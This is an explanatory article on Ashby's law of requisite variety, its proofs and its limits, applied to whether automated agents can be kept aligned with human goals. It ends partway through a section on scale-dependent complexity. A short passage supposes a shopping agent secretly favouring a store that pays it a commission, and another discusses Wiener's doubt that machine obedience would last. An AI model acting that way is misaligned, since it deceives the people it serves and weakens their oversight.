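# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the formal limits on keeping automated systems aligned with human goals

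## What does it mean for a machine to keep to a human goal?

Ashby's law of requisite variety is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived it from a simple game between two players in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under the law, a regulator can hold outcomes steady only to the extent that its responses vary with the disturbances it meets. For example, a thermostat that can only switch on a heater cannot cool a hot room. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have concluded from the law, and from later theorems about control and computation, that people cannot keep machines more capable than themselves to human goals. Whether this follows depends on what the theorems are about, and many of them concern a fairly simple arrangement of parts.

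### The parts of a control problem

A household furnace with a thermostat has all of these parts. The person who turns the dial is the *principal*, the party whose goal the machine has to carry out. The thermostat is the *regulator*, the part that chooses a response, which here means furnace on or furnace off. A *disturbance* is anything that would change the result if the regulator did nothing, such as wind, an open door or the steady leak of heat through the walls. The *outcome* is the temperature of the room, and the *acceptable set* is the range of temperatures that count as good enough. (Engineers often use the word "controller" for the regulator. Ashby uses it for the principal.)

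*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes such a furnace on a morning when it is 50°F outside. At 6 a.m. the setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace burns until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off, and lights again once the room is slightly too cool. The temperature keeps changing but stays close to the setting, which is all the goal requires. Insulation also helps by slowing the loss of heat. This is *buffering*, which reduces the disturbance passively, without any response from the regulator. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, which relies on its shell, with the fencer, who wears no armour and must parry each thrust.

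Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy dinner for six for less than £60 and have it delivered by seven. The person is the principal and the agent is the regulator. The disturbances include an empty shelf, a late courier and a guest who turns out to be allergic to nuts. The outcome is the dinner that arrives, along with whatever else the agent did to get it. The biggest change is in the acceptable set. Ashby allows for targets with several conditions, such as a thermostat that must usually stay between 36° and 37°C and must also recover from a ten-degree displacement within a minute, but those conditions can be written down. The set of dinners that would satisfy this person has no written description, and the instruction only stands in for it. Such a stand-in is a *proxy goal*. *Alignment* is the match between what the machine pursues and what its principal wants.

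In Ashby's diagram the regulator has two inputs, the disturbance and a target named by the principal. A perfect regulator produces whatever target the principal names, regardless of the disturbance, and so gives the principal complete control. In this model, a more capable regulator makes its principal more powerful, which is nearly the reverse of the worry about AI. This result depends on a condition that Ashby states in passing, that the regulator "must obey".

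### Feedback and feedforward

A regulator that uses *feedback* acts on errors that have already appeared in the outcome, while one that uses *feedforward* acts on the disturbance itself before it affects the outcome. A mouse that runs for its hole when a cat comes into view is using feedforward. The thermostat in Ashby's water bath has only feedback, since it cannot respond to a cold flask placed in it until the water has begun to cool.

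*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* illustrates the effect of feedback with a simplified cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph to the car's speed, and each 1% of uphill gradient takes away 5 mph. A throttle fixed at 6.5 degrees gives 65 mph on the level but only 60 mph on a 1% hill. If the regulator instead measures the speed and sets the throttle, in degrees, to ten times the shortfall from 65 mph, the speed settles at about 64.36 mph on the level and 64.31 mph on the hill. The hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5 mph, a reduction by a factor of 101. A designer can easily remove the constant shortfall by setting the target slightly high. Multiplying the error by a larger number would reduce the hill's effect further, but past some point the correction overshoots and each overshoot causes a larger one, the same instability that makes a public-address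 system squeal.

Feedforward could in principle do better. If the same car had a gradient sensor, the regulator could add half a degree of throttle for every 1% of slope and cancel the hill exactly, provided that figure was right. If the car were heavily loaded and the hill really took 6 mph off its speed, the car would run 1 mph too slow, and without feedback nothing would correct the error. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on chemical process control, lists as drawbacks that feedforward requires a measurement of the disturbance and at least a crude model of the process. Feedback needs little knowledge of the process, but it acts only after something has gone wrong. Plants therefore normally combine the two. In a boiler, feedforward adjusts the water supply as soon as the demand for steam changes, and feedback then removes the remaining error.

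The errand agent can use both. It can read that a shop has closed and go to another, and it can take note of a complaint about last week's fish. But the complaint comes after the dinner, which is too late for some errors.

### Measuring information

Both methods depend on information reaching the regulator, and much of the later theory is about how much information is enough. The measures come from the engineer Claude Shannon, whose *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured its information with a logarithm. With base 2, the unit is the *bit*, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Ashby's *variety* is the number of distinguishable states or moves, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, so four possible moves have a variety of four, or two bits.

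*Entropy* extends this to options that are not equally likely. It is the average uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose the principal wants one of four loaves. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the odds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 1.75 bits, because the agent could already guess correctly half the time.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowledge of one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

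I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Let the four loaves be equally likely again, two of them brown and two white, and let the principal leave a note with only the colour on it. The note cuts the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between note and wish is 1 bit.

A good regulator keeps the mutual information between disturbance and outcome low. Ashby imagines a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and then compares their temperature records. The buyer would find no sign of the disturbances in the better bath's record. To regulate this well, a system usually has to take in a good deal of information about the disturbance. For example, a fencer watches his opponent closely to avoid wounds that would lower his blood volume.

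*Channel capacity* is the most information a link can carry reliably in a given time. Shannon's simplest case is a noiseless teletype with 32 symbols, all of the same length and allowed in any order. Each symbol carries 5 bits, so at two symbols a second the capacity is 10 bits a second. If a principal had one of 1,024 equally likely wishes each day (10 bits) but could send the errand agent only one such symbol a day, the symbol could not identify the wish. The agent would have to guess among 32 candidates or find out in some other way.

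Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so in his theory a mistaken instruction takes up as much channel capacity as a correct one. Capacity, measured in bits, limits how much a principal can convey to a machine, but it doesn't measure whether the principal conveyed the right thing.

### Four questions

The worry that machines might not keep to human goals is older than most of the theorems that writers now cite for it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised it in a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that checkers programs which learned from past games could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but a fast machine can finish its task before they do. If people cannot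 intervene in time, he argued, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener argued from game programs, fables and invented cases, without a theorem, and his conclusion applies only to action too fast and too irrevocable to stop. Even so, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, finds a strong overlap between the essay and the forum's discussions of AI risk.

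Wiener's examples involve more than one kind of problem, as do the cases people bring up today. Together they raise at least four questions.

Ashby's law concerns whether a regulator can cope with the disturbances it faces. A furnace, for example, must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year. Ashby describes regulators that fail because they lack information, like a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, and others that fail because they cannot act on it, like a ship with a stuck rudder. An errand agent that knows of only one shop likewise cannot cope when that shop shuts.

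A machine can work correctly and still miss a human goal if its instructions don't capture what the person wants. For example, a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire will leave someone in the study cold. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* also retells the story of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Ashby's theory doesn't address this problem, because throughout his book he assumes that outside considerations have already fixed the goal and asks only how to reach it.

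One question is whether the machine will act on what the principal tells it. This hardly arises with a thermostat, because the dial is part of the mechanism. Ashby builds obedience into his diagram. Wiener doubted that obedience would last. He held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and cited clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their duller Roman masters. The analogy is rather loose, since the slave had interests of his own before anyone bought him. Much of the current dispute is about whether a machine would develop interests of its own.

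Machines differ in how easily a person can check whether they are keeping to a goal. A second thermometer is enough to check a thermostat. The errand agent's principal sees the dinner and the bill but perhaps none of the choices behind them. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. In his example of a bottle factory set to maximum production, the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Even a slow machine can cause such a loss if the information arrives too late to prevent it.

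The answers to these questions can differ for the same agent. A shopping agent might be very skilled and understand the request perfectly, yet still favour a store that pays it a commission, and its principal might discover this by reading the receipts. So a proof that no one can check every possible agent would not show that a given agent disobeys, and a proof that a channel is too narrow to carry all of a person's wishes would not show that the machine is incapable or that it would ignore the wishes it received.

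### What an impossibility theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing satisfying certain assumptions can do a certain thing. Unlike a report that every attempt so far has failed, it also applies to attempts no one has made yet, but only if they satisfy those assumptions.

Ashby proves that a regulator that works purely by feedback cannot be perfect. He assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes whenever the regulator responds to them in the same way. Suppose that a cold flask and a draught led to exactly the same water temperature. A regulator that responds only to temperature would respond to both in the same way, so by Ashby's assumption the temperatures would have to differ, which is a contradiction. There are therefore at least as many possible outcomes as disturbances, and in that sense the regulator has achieved nothing.

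Ashby's proof is sound, but thermostats still work because the proof is about the number of different outcomes, not the size of the differences between them. With feedback, the cruise control still produces a slightly different speed on every gradient, as the theorem requires, but the differences are about a hundredth as large as they are without it, which is what matters to the driver. Ashby himself notes that where harm comes in degrees, as it does for an animal that is slowly drying out, small errors can supply the information that prevents large ones. The proof also does not apply to a regulator that has another source of information, such as an errand agent that checks what a shop has in stock before it places the order.

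## What does the law of requisite variety say, and how is it proved?

Ashby proves the law of requisite variety by counting outcomes, as he does in his proof that pure feedback cannot be perfect. He describes a game between two players, D, who represents the disturbance, and R, who represents the regulator. They play on a table of letters. D picks a row, and R sees which row D has picked and then picks a column. The letter in that cell is the outcome, and R wins if it is the letter R wanted.

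### The table game

Ashby starts with a table that favors R. Its three rows read b a c, a c b and c b a, under columns α, β and γ. R can get a every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could force b or c just as easily, and so could serve a principal who wanted to choose the target.

His next table is less even:

| | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | b | d | a | a |
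| Row 2 | a | d | a | d |
| Row 3 | d | a | a | a |
| Row 4 | d | b | a | b |
| Row 5 | d | a | b | d |

R can always get an a and can always get a d, but cannot get a b when D picks row 2 or row 3. The table contains no c. The γ column contains a four times, so if D never picked row 5, R could always get an a by playing γ, without looking at D's moves.

No useful rule covers every possible table, so Ashby restricts himself to tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In these tables, if R keeps to one column, every change in D's move changes the outcome. (His proof about feedback makes the same assumption.) His main example has nine rows and three columns:

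| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | f | f | k |
| Row 2 | k | e | f |
| Row 3 | m | k | a |
| Row 4 | b | b | b |
| Row 5 | c | q | c |
| Row 6 | h | h | m |
| Row 7 | j | d | d |
| Row 8 | a | p | j |
| Row 9 | l | n | h |

Suppose R's goal is to get as few different letters as possible, no matter which ones. R can answer row 1 with γ, row 2 with α and row 3 with β, and get k each time. But each column has only one k, and R has now used all three, so the outcome in row 4 must be a new letter.

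The general proof follows the same reasoning. An outcome can appear at most once in each column, so in a table with c columns, R can produce it in at most c rows. If the table has r rows and D eventually plays them all, there must be at least r/c different outcomes. In the example, that is 9/3, or three.

R has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible strategies for this table, and the theorem shows that every one of them leaves at least three outcomes. The actual minimum for this table is five. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 share a letter, so those rows always produce five different outcomes, and R can keep the outcome to k, b, c, h or j in every row. The bound of three is the best a regulator could do with the most favourable table of this size, and a real table may be much worse.

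In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R the variety of the regulator's moves and V_O the variety of the outcomes, all in bits, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

For the nine-row table, this gives 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of three. Each bit of variety in the regulator can remove at most one bit from the outcomes, which Ashby summarized by saying that only variety can destroy variety.

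*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), a survey of systems thinking, prints the inequality the wrong way round, with V_O less than or equal to V_D − V_R. This version would guarantee that a regulator with enough moves succeeds. The nine-row table is a counterexample, since it leaves five outcomes and the reversed inequality allows at most three. When the regulator has more moves than there are disturbances, the correct inequality places no limit on the outcomes, because there is always at least one.

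A row can stand for a whole combination of events, so this simple-looking game can represent much more complex regulation. A cyclist who might meet any of five kinds of traffic together with any of four kinds of gust faces 20 rows. Ashby also describes a railway signalman who has to handle several trains at once. For him, a row is the full pattern of approaching trains, a column is a full setting of signals and points, and the outcome is the pattern in which the trains leave. The table represents what he cannot change, such as the layout of the track.

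### From counting to information

The counting proof ignores how often each disturbance occurs. Ashby gives a second proof for disturbances that arrive continually and with different probabilities, using entropy instead of the number of moves. Let D be the disturbance, R the regulator's response and E the outcome.

The rule against repeats in a column becomes an assumption about uncertainty:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

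Once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. This holds for the tables above because each disturbance in a given column leads to a different outcome, so anyone who knew the column and saw the outcome could work out the disturbance.

The proof starts from the joint entropy of D and R, the uncertainty about both together. There are two ways to add it up, so

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R)

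By the assumption, replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) can only make the right-hand side larger or leave it unchanged:

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R)

Knowing R's move cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E|R) is at most H(E), and

H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

Moving H(R) to the other side gives the entropy form of the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The online scan of Ashby's book misprints the conditional term in this last line as the entropy of E given D. His next sentences leave no doubt that he meant R given D, and Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, print it correctly. They also point out that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the regulator's response and the disturbance. The law can therefore be written more briefly:

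H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

In this form, the variety of the regulator's moves matters only to the extent that the moves depend on the disturbance. A regulator that picks its moves at random has plenty of variety, but its moves have no mutual information with the disturbance, so it does no better than a regulator that never moves.

A dial with four positions makes the arithmetic easy. D turns the dial clockwise by zero, one, two or three quarter-turns, all equally likely, so H(D) is 2 bits. R then turns it back by zero, one, two or three quarter-turns. The outcome is the position in which the dial ends up. Here are five ways for R to play, with all quantities in bits:

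| R's method | H(R) | H(R given D) | Mutual information | Lower bound on H(E) | Actual H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks one of four moves at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sees only whether D's turn was small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3), and turns back by 0 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees the same, but tosses a coin between the two turns that might be right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
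| Sees D's turn exactly and reverses it | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The player who tosses a coin uses all four moves, twice as many as the player who always turns back by 0 or 2, but has the same information about D. The extra variety only makes the result less predictable.

*The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page by Heylighen and Joslyn, treats H(R|D) as a measure of the regulator's ignorance. H(R|D) is zero when the disturbance fully determines the response, as in a thermostat that heats whenever the room is too cold, and equals H(R) when the regulator acts blindly. The page credits the systems theorist Aulin with adding this term to the law, although Ashby's own entropy proof already contains it. Heylighen and Joslyn also note that most complex regulators fall between these extremes, making educated guesses and using feedback to correct the wrong ones.

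### Buffering

Ashby's assumption about columns fails when something passive absorbs part of the disturbance. In the five-row table, a regulator that always plays α faces five disturbances but gets only three outcomes, a, b and d.

To allow for this, suppose an outcome can appear up to k times in a column. It can then answer at most k × c rows, so R needs at least r/(kc) outcomes. In logarithms,

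V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − log₂ k

The entropy version has a similar term. If buffering removes up to K bits of uncertainty, so that H(E|R) is at least H(D|R) − K, the same derivation gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

A regulator does not always need at least as many responses as there are disturbances, although many people quote the law in this simpler form. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the simpler form as a general rule because it ignores buffering. In the table with five rows, R can also get an a against all five disturbances with only two moves, γ for the first four rows and β for the fifth. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes cybernetics as a foundation for designing AI agents, still uses the simpler form, stating that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. That is true if every disturbance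 needs its own response, but may be false otherwise.

Principia Cybernetica Web gives a bacterium as an example of a regulator with very little variety. It can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. This is less of an exception to the law than it looks, because the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and 20 choices in a row allow more than a million different sequences (20 bits). It also doesn't need to reach a particular spot, since anywhere with food and no poison will do.

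### Shannon's correction channel

Ashby used Shannon's measure of entropy, and he found that his law closely resembled Theorem 10 of Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He writes in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, that he noticed the connection only after he had arrived at the law.

Shannon imagines a noisy line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line delivers 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the person at the far end doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon calls the uncertainty that remains about the original message, once the received one is known, the *equivocation*. For this line it is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, which is subtracted from the original 1,000.

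Suppose an observer can see both the original message and the received one, and can send corrections over a separate line. By Theorem 10, the corrections can be encoded to remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if the correction line's capacity is at least equal to the equivocation. For the noisy line above, 81 bits a second would be enough, but 80 would not.

To prove the impossibility, Shannon shows that a correction signal cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy. If x is the original message, y the received message and z the correction signal,

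H(x|y,z) ≥ H(x|y) − H(z)

Ashby's law relies on the same fact. The disturbance corresponds to the noise, the regulator to the correction line, and the regulator's response to the correction signal. The message to be preserved has zero entropy because the regulator's task is to keep the outcome constant. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

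Girolami and colleagues call Ashby's law a generalisation of Shannon's Theorem 10, *What is a Systems Approach?* calls it a restatement, and Krippendorff's Principia Cybernetica Web entry, *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, calls the theorem an isomorph of the law, meaning that the two have the same structure. All three slightly overstate the match, which covers only the negative half of Shannon's theorem. Shannon also proves that a good enough correction line can correct the errors, and Ashby's law has no counterpart to that. Shannon's observer can encode corrections over long stretches of the message, with some delay, whereas a regulator has to work with the table it is given, which may be as awkward as the one with nine rows.

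*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* applies the channel version of the law to AI agents. In this version, the entropy of the output is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the capacity of the regulator's channel. The paper concludes that even a perfect regulator must let through any entropy beyond that capacity. This again needs qualifying, because buffering could absorb some or all of the excess.

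### A ship and a general

Ashby uses the channel version to quantify what real regulators can do, and he sets his readers some exercises. In one, the officers on a ship's bridge have two means of control. The telegraph to the engine room can signal one of nine speeds, at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Experience shows that these are normally enough to keep the ship safe. The reader has to work out how varied the gusts, traffic and shoals can be.

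The telegraph carries log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, every five seconds, or about 0.63 bits a second. The wheel carries log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits a second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits a second. Over five seconds, the bridge can choose among 9 × 50⁵, or about 2.8 billion, combinations of orders. If control is normally sufficient, the disturbances that threaten the ship must normally amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second.

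The estimate covers only the disturbances that need their own response. It can be this low even on the open sea, where no two waves are the same, because the hull absorbs most waves without any order from the bridge and the ship is usually safe on any of a wide range of courses. The estimate is also an upper limit on what the bridge can do, since it assumes that the wheel can move from any position to any other within a second.

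In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him intelligence at 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. Better intelligence alone would not solve his problem, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Information has to pass from the disturbance through the regulator to the action, so the stage with the least capacity limits how much he can regulate.

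### Which outcomes are good

Neither proof refers to whether an outcome is good. In Ashby's first table, a player who wants outcome a but forces b every time has still reduced the variety of outcomes to one, the lowest possible. Likewise, a heating system that holds a living room at exactly 5°C in all weather has reduced the entropy of the outcome to zero. Girolami and colleagues make this point about control in general. Because lowering entropy does not pick out the desired state, they suggest judging a regulator by a cost function, which measures how bad each outcome is for the task.

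Entropy can also understate the importance of a rare disaster. Suppose a disturbance that would sink the ship occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and the other hours are all alike. The entropy of this disturbance is only about 0.011 bits an hour, so a regulator that ignored it could keep the entropy of outcomes near zero and still let the ship sink. The counting version of the law at least gives the rare disturbance the same weight as any other.

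If m outcomes are acceptable instead of one, the minimum number of moves the regulator needs falls from r/k to r/(km). Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance, whose camera needs at least twenty settings to make all the negatives equally dense and sharp. If the photographer would accept four grades of negative, the law would require only five settings. Five might still not be enough, because the law does not guarantee that the outcomes the camera can produce are the acceptable ones.

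In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve gin to Mrs B and sherry to either of the men, so two drinks are enough for three guests. The whisky adds to his variety of moves but doesn't help, because none of the guests drink it.

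If the only outcomes are "pleased" and "not pleased", a column with three rows must repeat an outcome, so Ashby's original assumption cannot hold. One solution is to count the guests differently. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022), which extends the law to systems with many parts, counts two states of the environment as different only if they require different behaviour from the system. Mr A and Mr C then count as a single disturbance, and the butler needs exactly as many drinks as there are disturbances. *What is a Systems Approach?* counts in the same way and concedes in a footnote that this "does a lot of the work" in the law. Writers disagree about how much content the law then has. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology.

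The counting isn't always clear-cut, either. With brandy in the cellar, Mr C could be grouped with either Mr A or Mrs B, although those two have no drink in common. The number of disturbances now depends on the goal as well as the environment. For an agent sent out to buy dinner, a hundred possible shortages at the shop count as one disturbance if the same takeaway would do in every case, but may count as a hundred if the principal wants each missing item replaced by its closest equivalent.

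## Is the law a fact about the world, a theorem or a tautology?

Ashby thought no experiment could overturn his law. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he argues that it has nothing to do with the properties of matter, so no new device, circuit or chemical element could break it. It concerns the ways a rectangular table can be filled in, and experiments can only supply the tables. He compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and concludes that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He did not think this made the law trivial, and he offered the entropy proof as evidence that it holds well beyond his game.

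Others have placed the law closer to the laws of nature. *Law*, Krippendorff's dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, puts it beside the conservation laws of physics, as a statement that rules out what is never in fact observed. But a machine that produced energy from nothing would refute the conservation of energy, and it is hard to imagine a machine that would refute Ashby's law. If an engineer built a regulator that used three responses to keep the outcome the same under nine disturbances, other engineers would conclude that some response gave the same outcome for several disturbances. The law assumes this doesn't happen, so the regulator wouldn't be a counterexample.

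The law is therefore a theorem, and it applies to a real system only if the system meets its assumptions. A hotel manager with 45 guests and 40 rooms can calculate that five guests must be turned away if nobody shares, but has to ask the guests whether anyone is willing to. Similarly, Ashby proved what happens when no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, but someone has to examine a particular heating system to find out whether it meets that condition.

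### A limited tautology

A tautology is a statement that is true because of its form or definitions. Dewhurst called the law a limited tautology, and argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. On this view, adding variety to the regulator is one strategy among others, suited to certain situations.

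Ashby's reason for restricting the tables somewhat supports this. He left out tables with repeated outcomes in a column because they made R's game too easy to be of interest, but an engineer would welcome an easy game.

Suppose a greenhouse has to cope with 64 kinds of weather and has a vent with eight positions. If no position gives the same temperature in two kinds of weather, at least 64/8 = 8 temperatures will occur. A designer who wants only two temperatures, and knows only that variety destroys variety, will order a vent with 32 positions. Thicker glass might work just as well. If it made each vent position give the same temperature in up to four kinds of weather, the minimum would fall to 64/(4 × 8) = 2 with the original vent. The designer could also grow a hardier crop, or move the greenhouse out of the wind so that it faces fewer kinds of weather.

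Advice that overlooks such options is easy to find. Principia Cybernetica Web infers from the law that a system should always try to maximise its internal variety, because the variety of perturbations it might meet is unlimited. Yet a few lines earlier, the same page includes a term for buffering in the inequality.

That term is the best reply to Dewhurst, because the full inequality covers thicker glass and a sheltered site as well as a better vent. His objection therefore weakens the slogan more than the theorem. A necessary truth can also help a designer avoid a hopeless plan. A designer who has confirmed that the conditions hold knows, before building anything, that the old vent and ordinary glass will leave at least eight temperatures.

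### Checking the conditions

The greenhouse's owner could begin by checking the list of disturbances against weather records, since the law assumes that every disturbance on the list really occurs. Ten years of records may still miss a storm that comes once in fifty years. The calculated minimum will be too high if the list includes weather that never occurs, and omitting the rare storm will make the vent look adequate when it isn't.

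To test the assumption about repeated outcomes, the owner would lock the vent at each position in turn, wait for each kind of weather and note the temperature. The value of k is the largest number of weathers that give the same temperature at any one position. Testing only with the vent shut is not enough, because the number can differ between positions. In Ashby's five-row table, someone who tested only column α would see outcome a once and miss the four times it appears in column γ. For the entropy form of the law, the owner would need records long enough to estimate how uncertain the weather and the temperature each remain once the vent position is known.

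The result depends on how finely the owner measures outcomes, and the owner has to decide which differences matter. If the owner measures temperature to a hundredth of a degree, hardly any two kinds of weather would give the same outcome. If the only outcomes are live tomatoes and dead ones, most kinds of weather would give the same one.

Ashby also takes the table as given, and calls it "the hard external world". The same weather and vent position must always give the same temperature, which the owner can test by repeating some of the trials. If the results differ because the tomato plants have grown and now shade the floor, their growth is a further disturbance and needs its own rows.

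Moves count only if the regulator can make them in time. A vent that takes an hour to travel from end to end can reach only some of its eight positions during a ten-minute hailstorm. Over a slow change of season it can be adjusted many times, so the owner should count sequences of positions, of which there are far more than eight.

### "As complex as what it controls"

*Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's papers, finds that many references to the law distort it or have only a tenuous connection with what he wrote. Many people know the law only as the maxim that a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. If the maxim were true, people could not control a machine more complex than themselves, and there would be little left to debate about whether they could keep such a machine aligned with their goals.

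Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, a dictionary entry by Umpleby, gives a mild form of the maxim, that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, moves from variety to complexity and holds that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. His example is an industrial robot that installs four types of screw and so must distinguish at least four situations. If the factory adds two more types, the robot must distinguish six. The example is right, but it concerns the number of different jobs the robot has to do, and the factory around it could become far more complex without adding to that number.

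A further problem is that Gershenson's definition of complexity multiplies emergence, a normalised form of entropy, by self-organisation, which is high when entropy is low. A completely unpredictable environment therefore has no self-organisation and no complexity. But under Ashby's entropy bound, for a given number of disturbances, a regulator needs the most variety when they are all equally likely, so his proof doesn't apply to complexity in this sense. Gershenson does report that self-organising traffic lights came close to the best possible performance, and fell furthest short at the traffic densities where the lights were less complex than the traffic. This suggests that comparing the two complexities is useful for traffic lights, but it doesn't establish a general law.

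The tortoise's shell is the clearest counterexample to the maxim. A fox is far more complex than the shell, which has only one state and so a variety of zero bits. The shell still protects the tortoise, because it reduces many different bites and blows to the same negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Ashby puts bark, blubber and the human skull in the same class. They limit what an attacker can do to the animal or tree without controlling the attacker.

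Heylighen and Joslyn's counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. They argue that variety can fall without a regulator because some changes happen more easily in one direction than in the other. For instance, a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Similarly, a bacterium that slows down near food and speeds up near poison tends to end up near food and away from poison. Heylighen and Joslyn go too far in adding that it escapes all dangers this way, since a random path sometimes leads into poison.

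When outcomes repeat, the number of moves R needs has no fixed relation to the number of disturbances. If someone added a million rows to Ashby's five-row table, each with an a under γ, R could still get an a every time with only γ and β. R needs a set of moves that includes an acceptable response to every disturbance, and enough information to choose among them. The size of the smallest such set depends on the table and the goal, and a very complex system may need only a small one.

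### Knowing which response is right

Extra moves do little for a regulator that can't match them to disturbances. Arvid Aulin's version of the law accounts for this with the term H(R|D), the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. Principia Cybernetica Web concludes from Aulin's version that a designer can add buffering, add moves, or reduce the uncertainty about which move to make.

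Giving a regulator more moves can make it harder to choose the right one. Suppose each disturbance has exactly one right response and the regulator guesses. It will be right a quarter of the time with four moves, but only one time in 64 with 64 moves. Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that the regulator's knowledge has to grow along with its variety, and they link this to a later theorem by Conant and Ashby about regulators and models.

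H(R|D) measures how consistently R responds to D, but they treat a low value as knowledge. In the example of the dial with four positions, R is supposed to turn the dial back after D has turned it. Suppose R sees D's turn exactly but repeats it in the same direction. R's move depends completely on D's, so H(R|D) is zero, the value they take to mean complete knowledge. But D's turns of zero, one, two and three quarters become zero, two, four and six quarters, so the dial ends upside down half the time. The bound is zero bits, while the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. A thermostat wired backwards has the same fault because it responds consistently to temperature but heats a room that is already warm.

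Aulin, writing as Aulin-Ahmavaara (1979), also extended Ashby's theory to social hierarchies in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy*. Joslyn (1993), in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, quotes his conclusion that the weaker and more uncertain the regulators are, the more hierarchy an organisation needs to get the same result. Aulin added that hierarchy can compensate for weak regulators only "to a certain extent". One reason is that people who act together under a leader cannot also act separately.

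### Variety at each scale

Ashby's law compares totals, so it doesn't account for whether the parts of a system act together or separately. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) identifies this as a limitation, because an organism can deflect small impacts without a specific response but must respond to large ones or perish. However, even something as small as a single bacterium may multiply and kill its host. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, point out that the body has different systems for different scales. Muscles act together to catch a baseball, while immune cells act largely independently to kill a bacterium, so neither system can do the other's job.

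In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam turn the idea into a theorem. They divide a system into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, all of the same size. For each part they define a matching part of the environment, y₁, y₂ and so on, which consists of the conditions that require different behaviour from that part of the system. The system *matches* its environment if

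H(yᵢ|xᵢ) = 0 for every i

This means anyone who saw what a part did could tell which condition it faced. Each part needs its own range of responses, even if the system as a whole has plenty.

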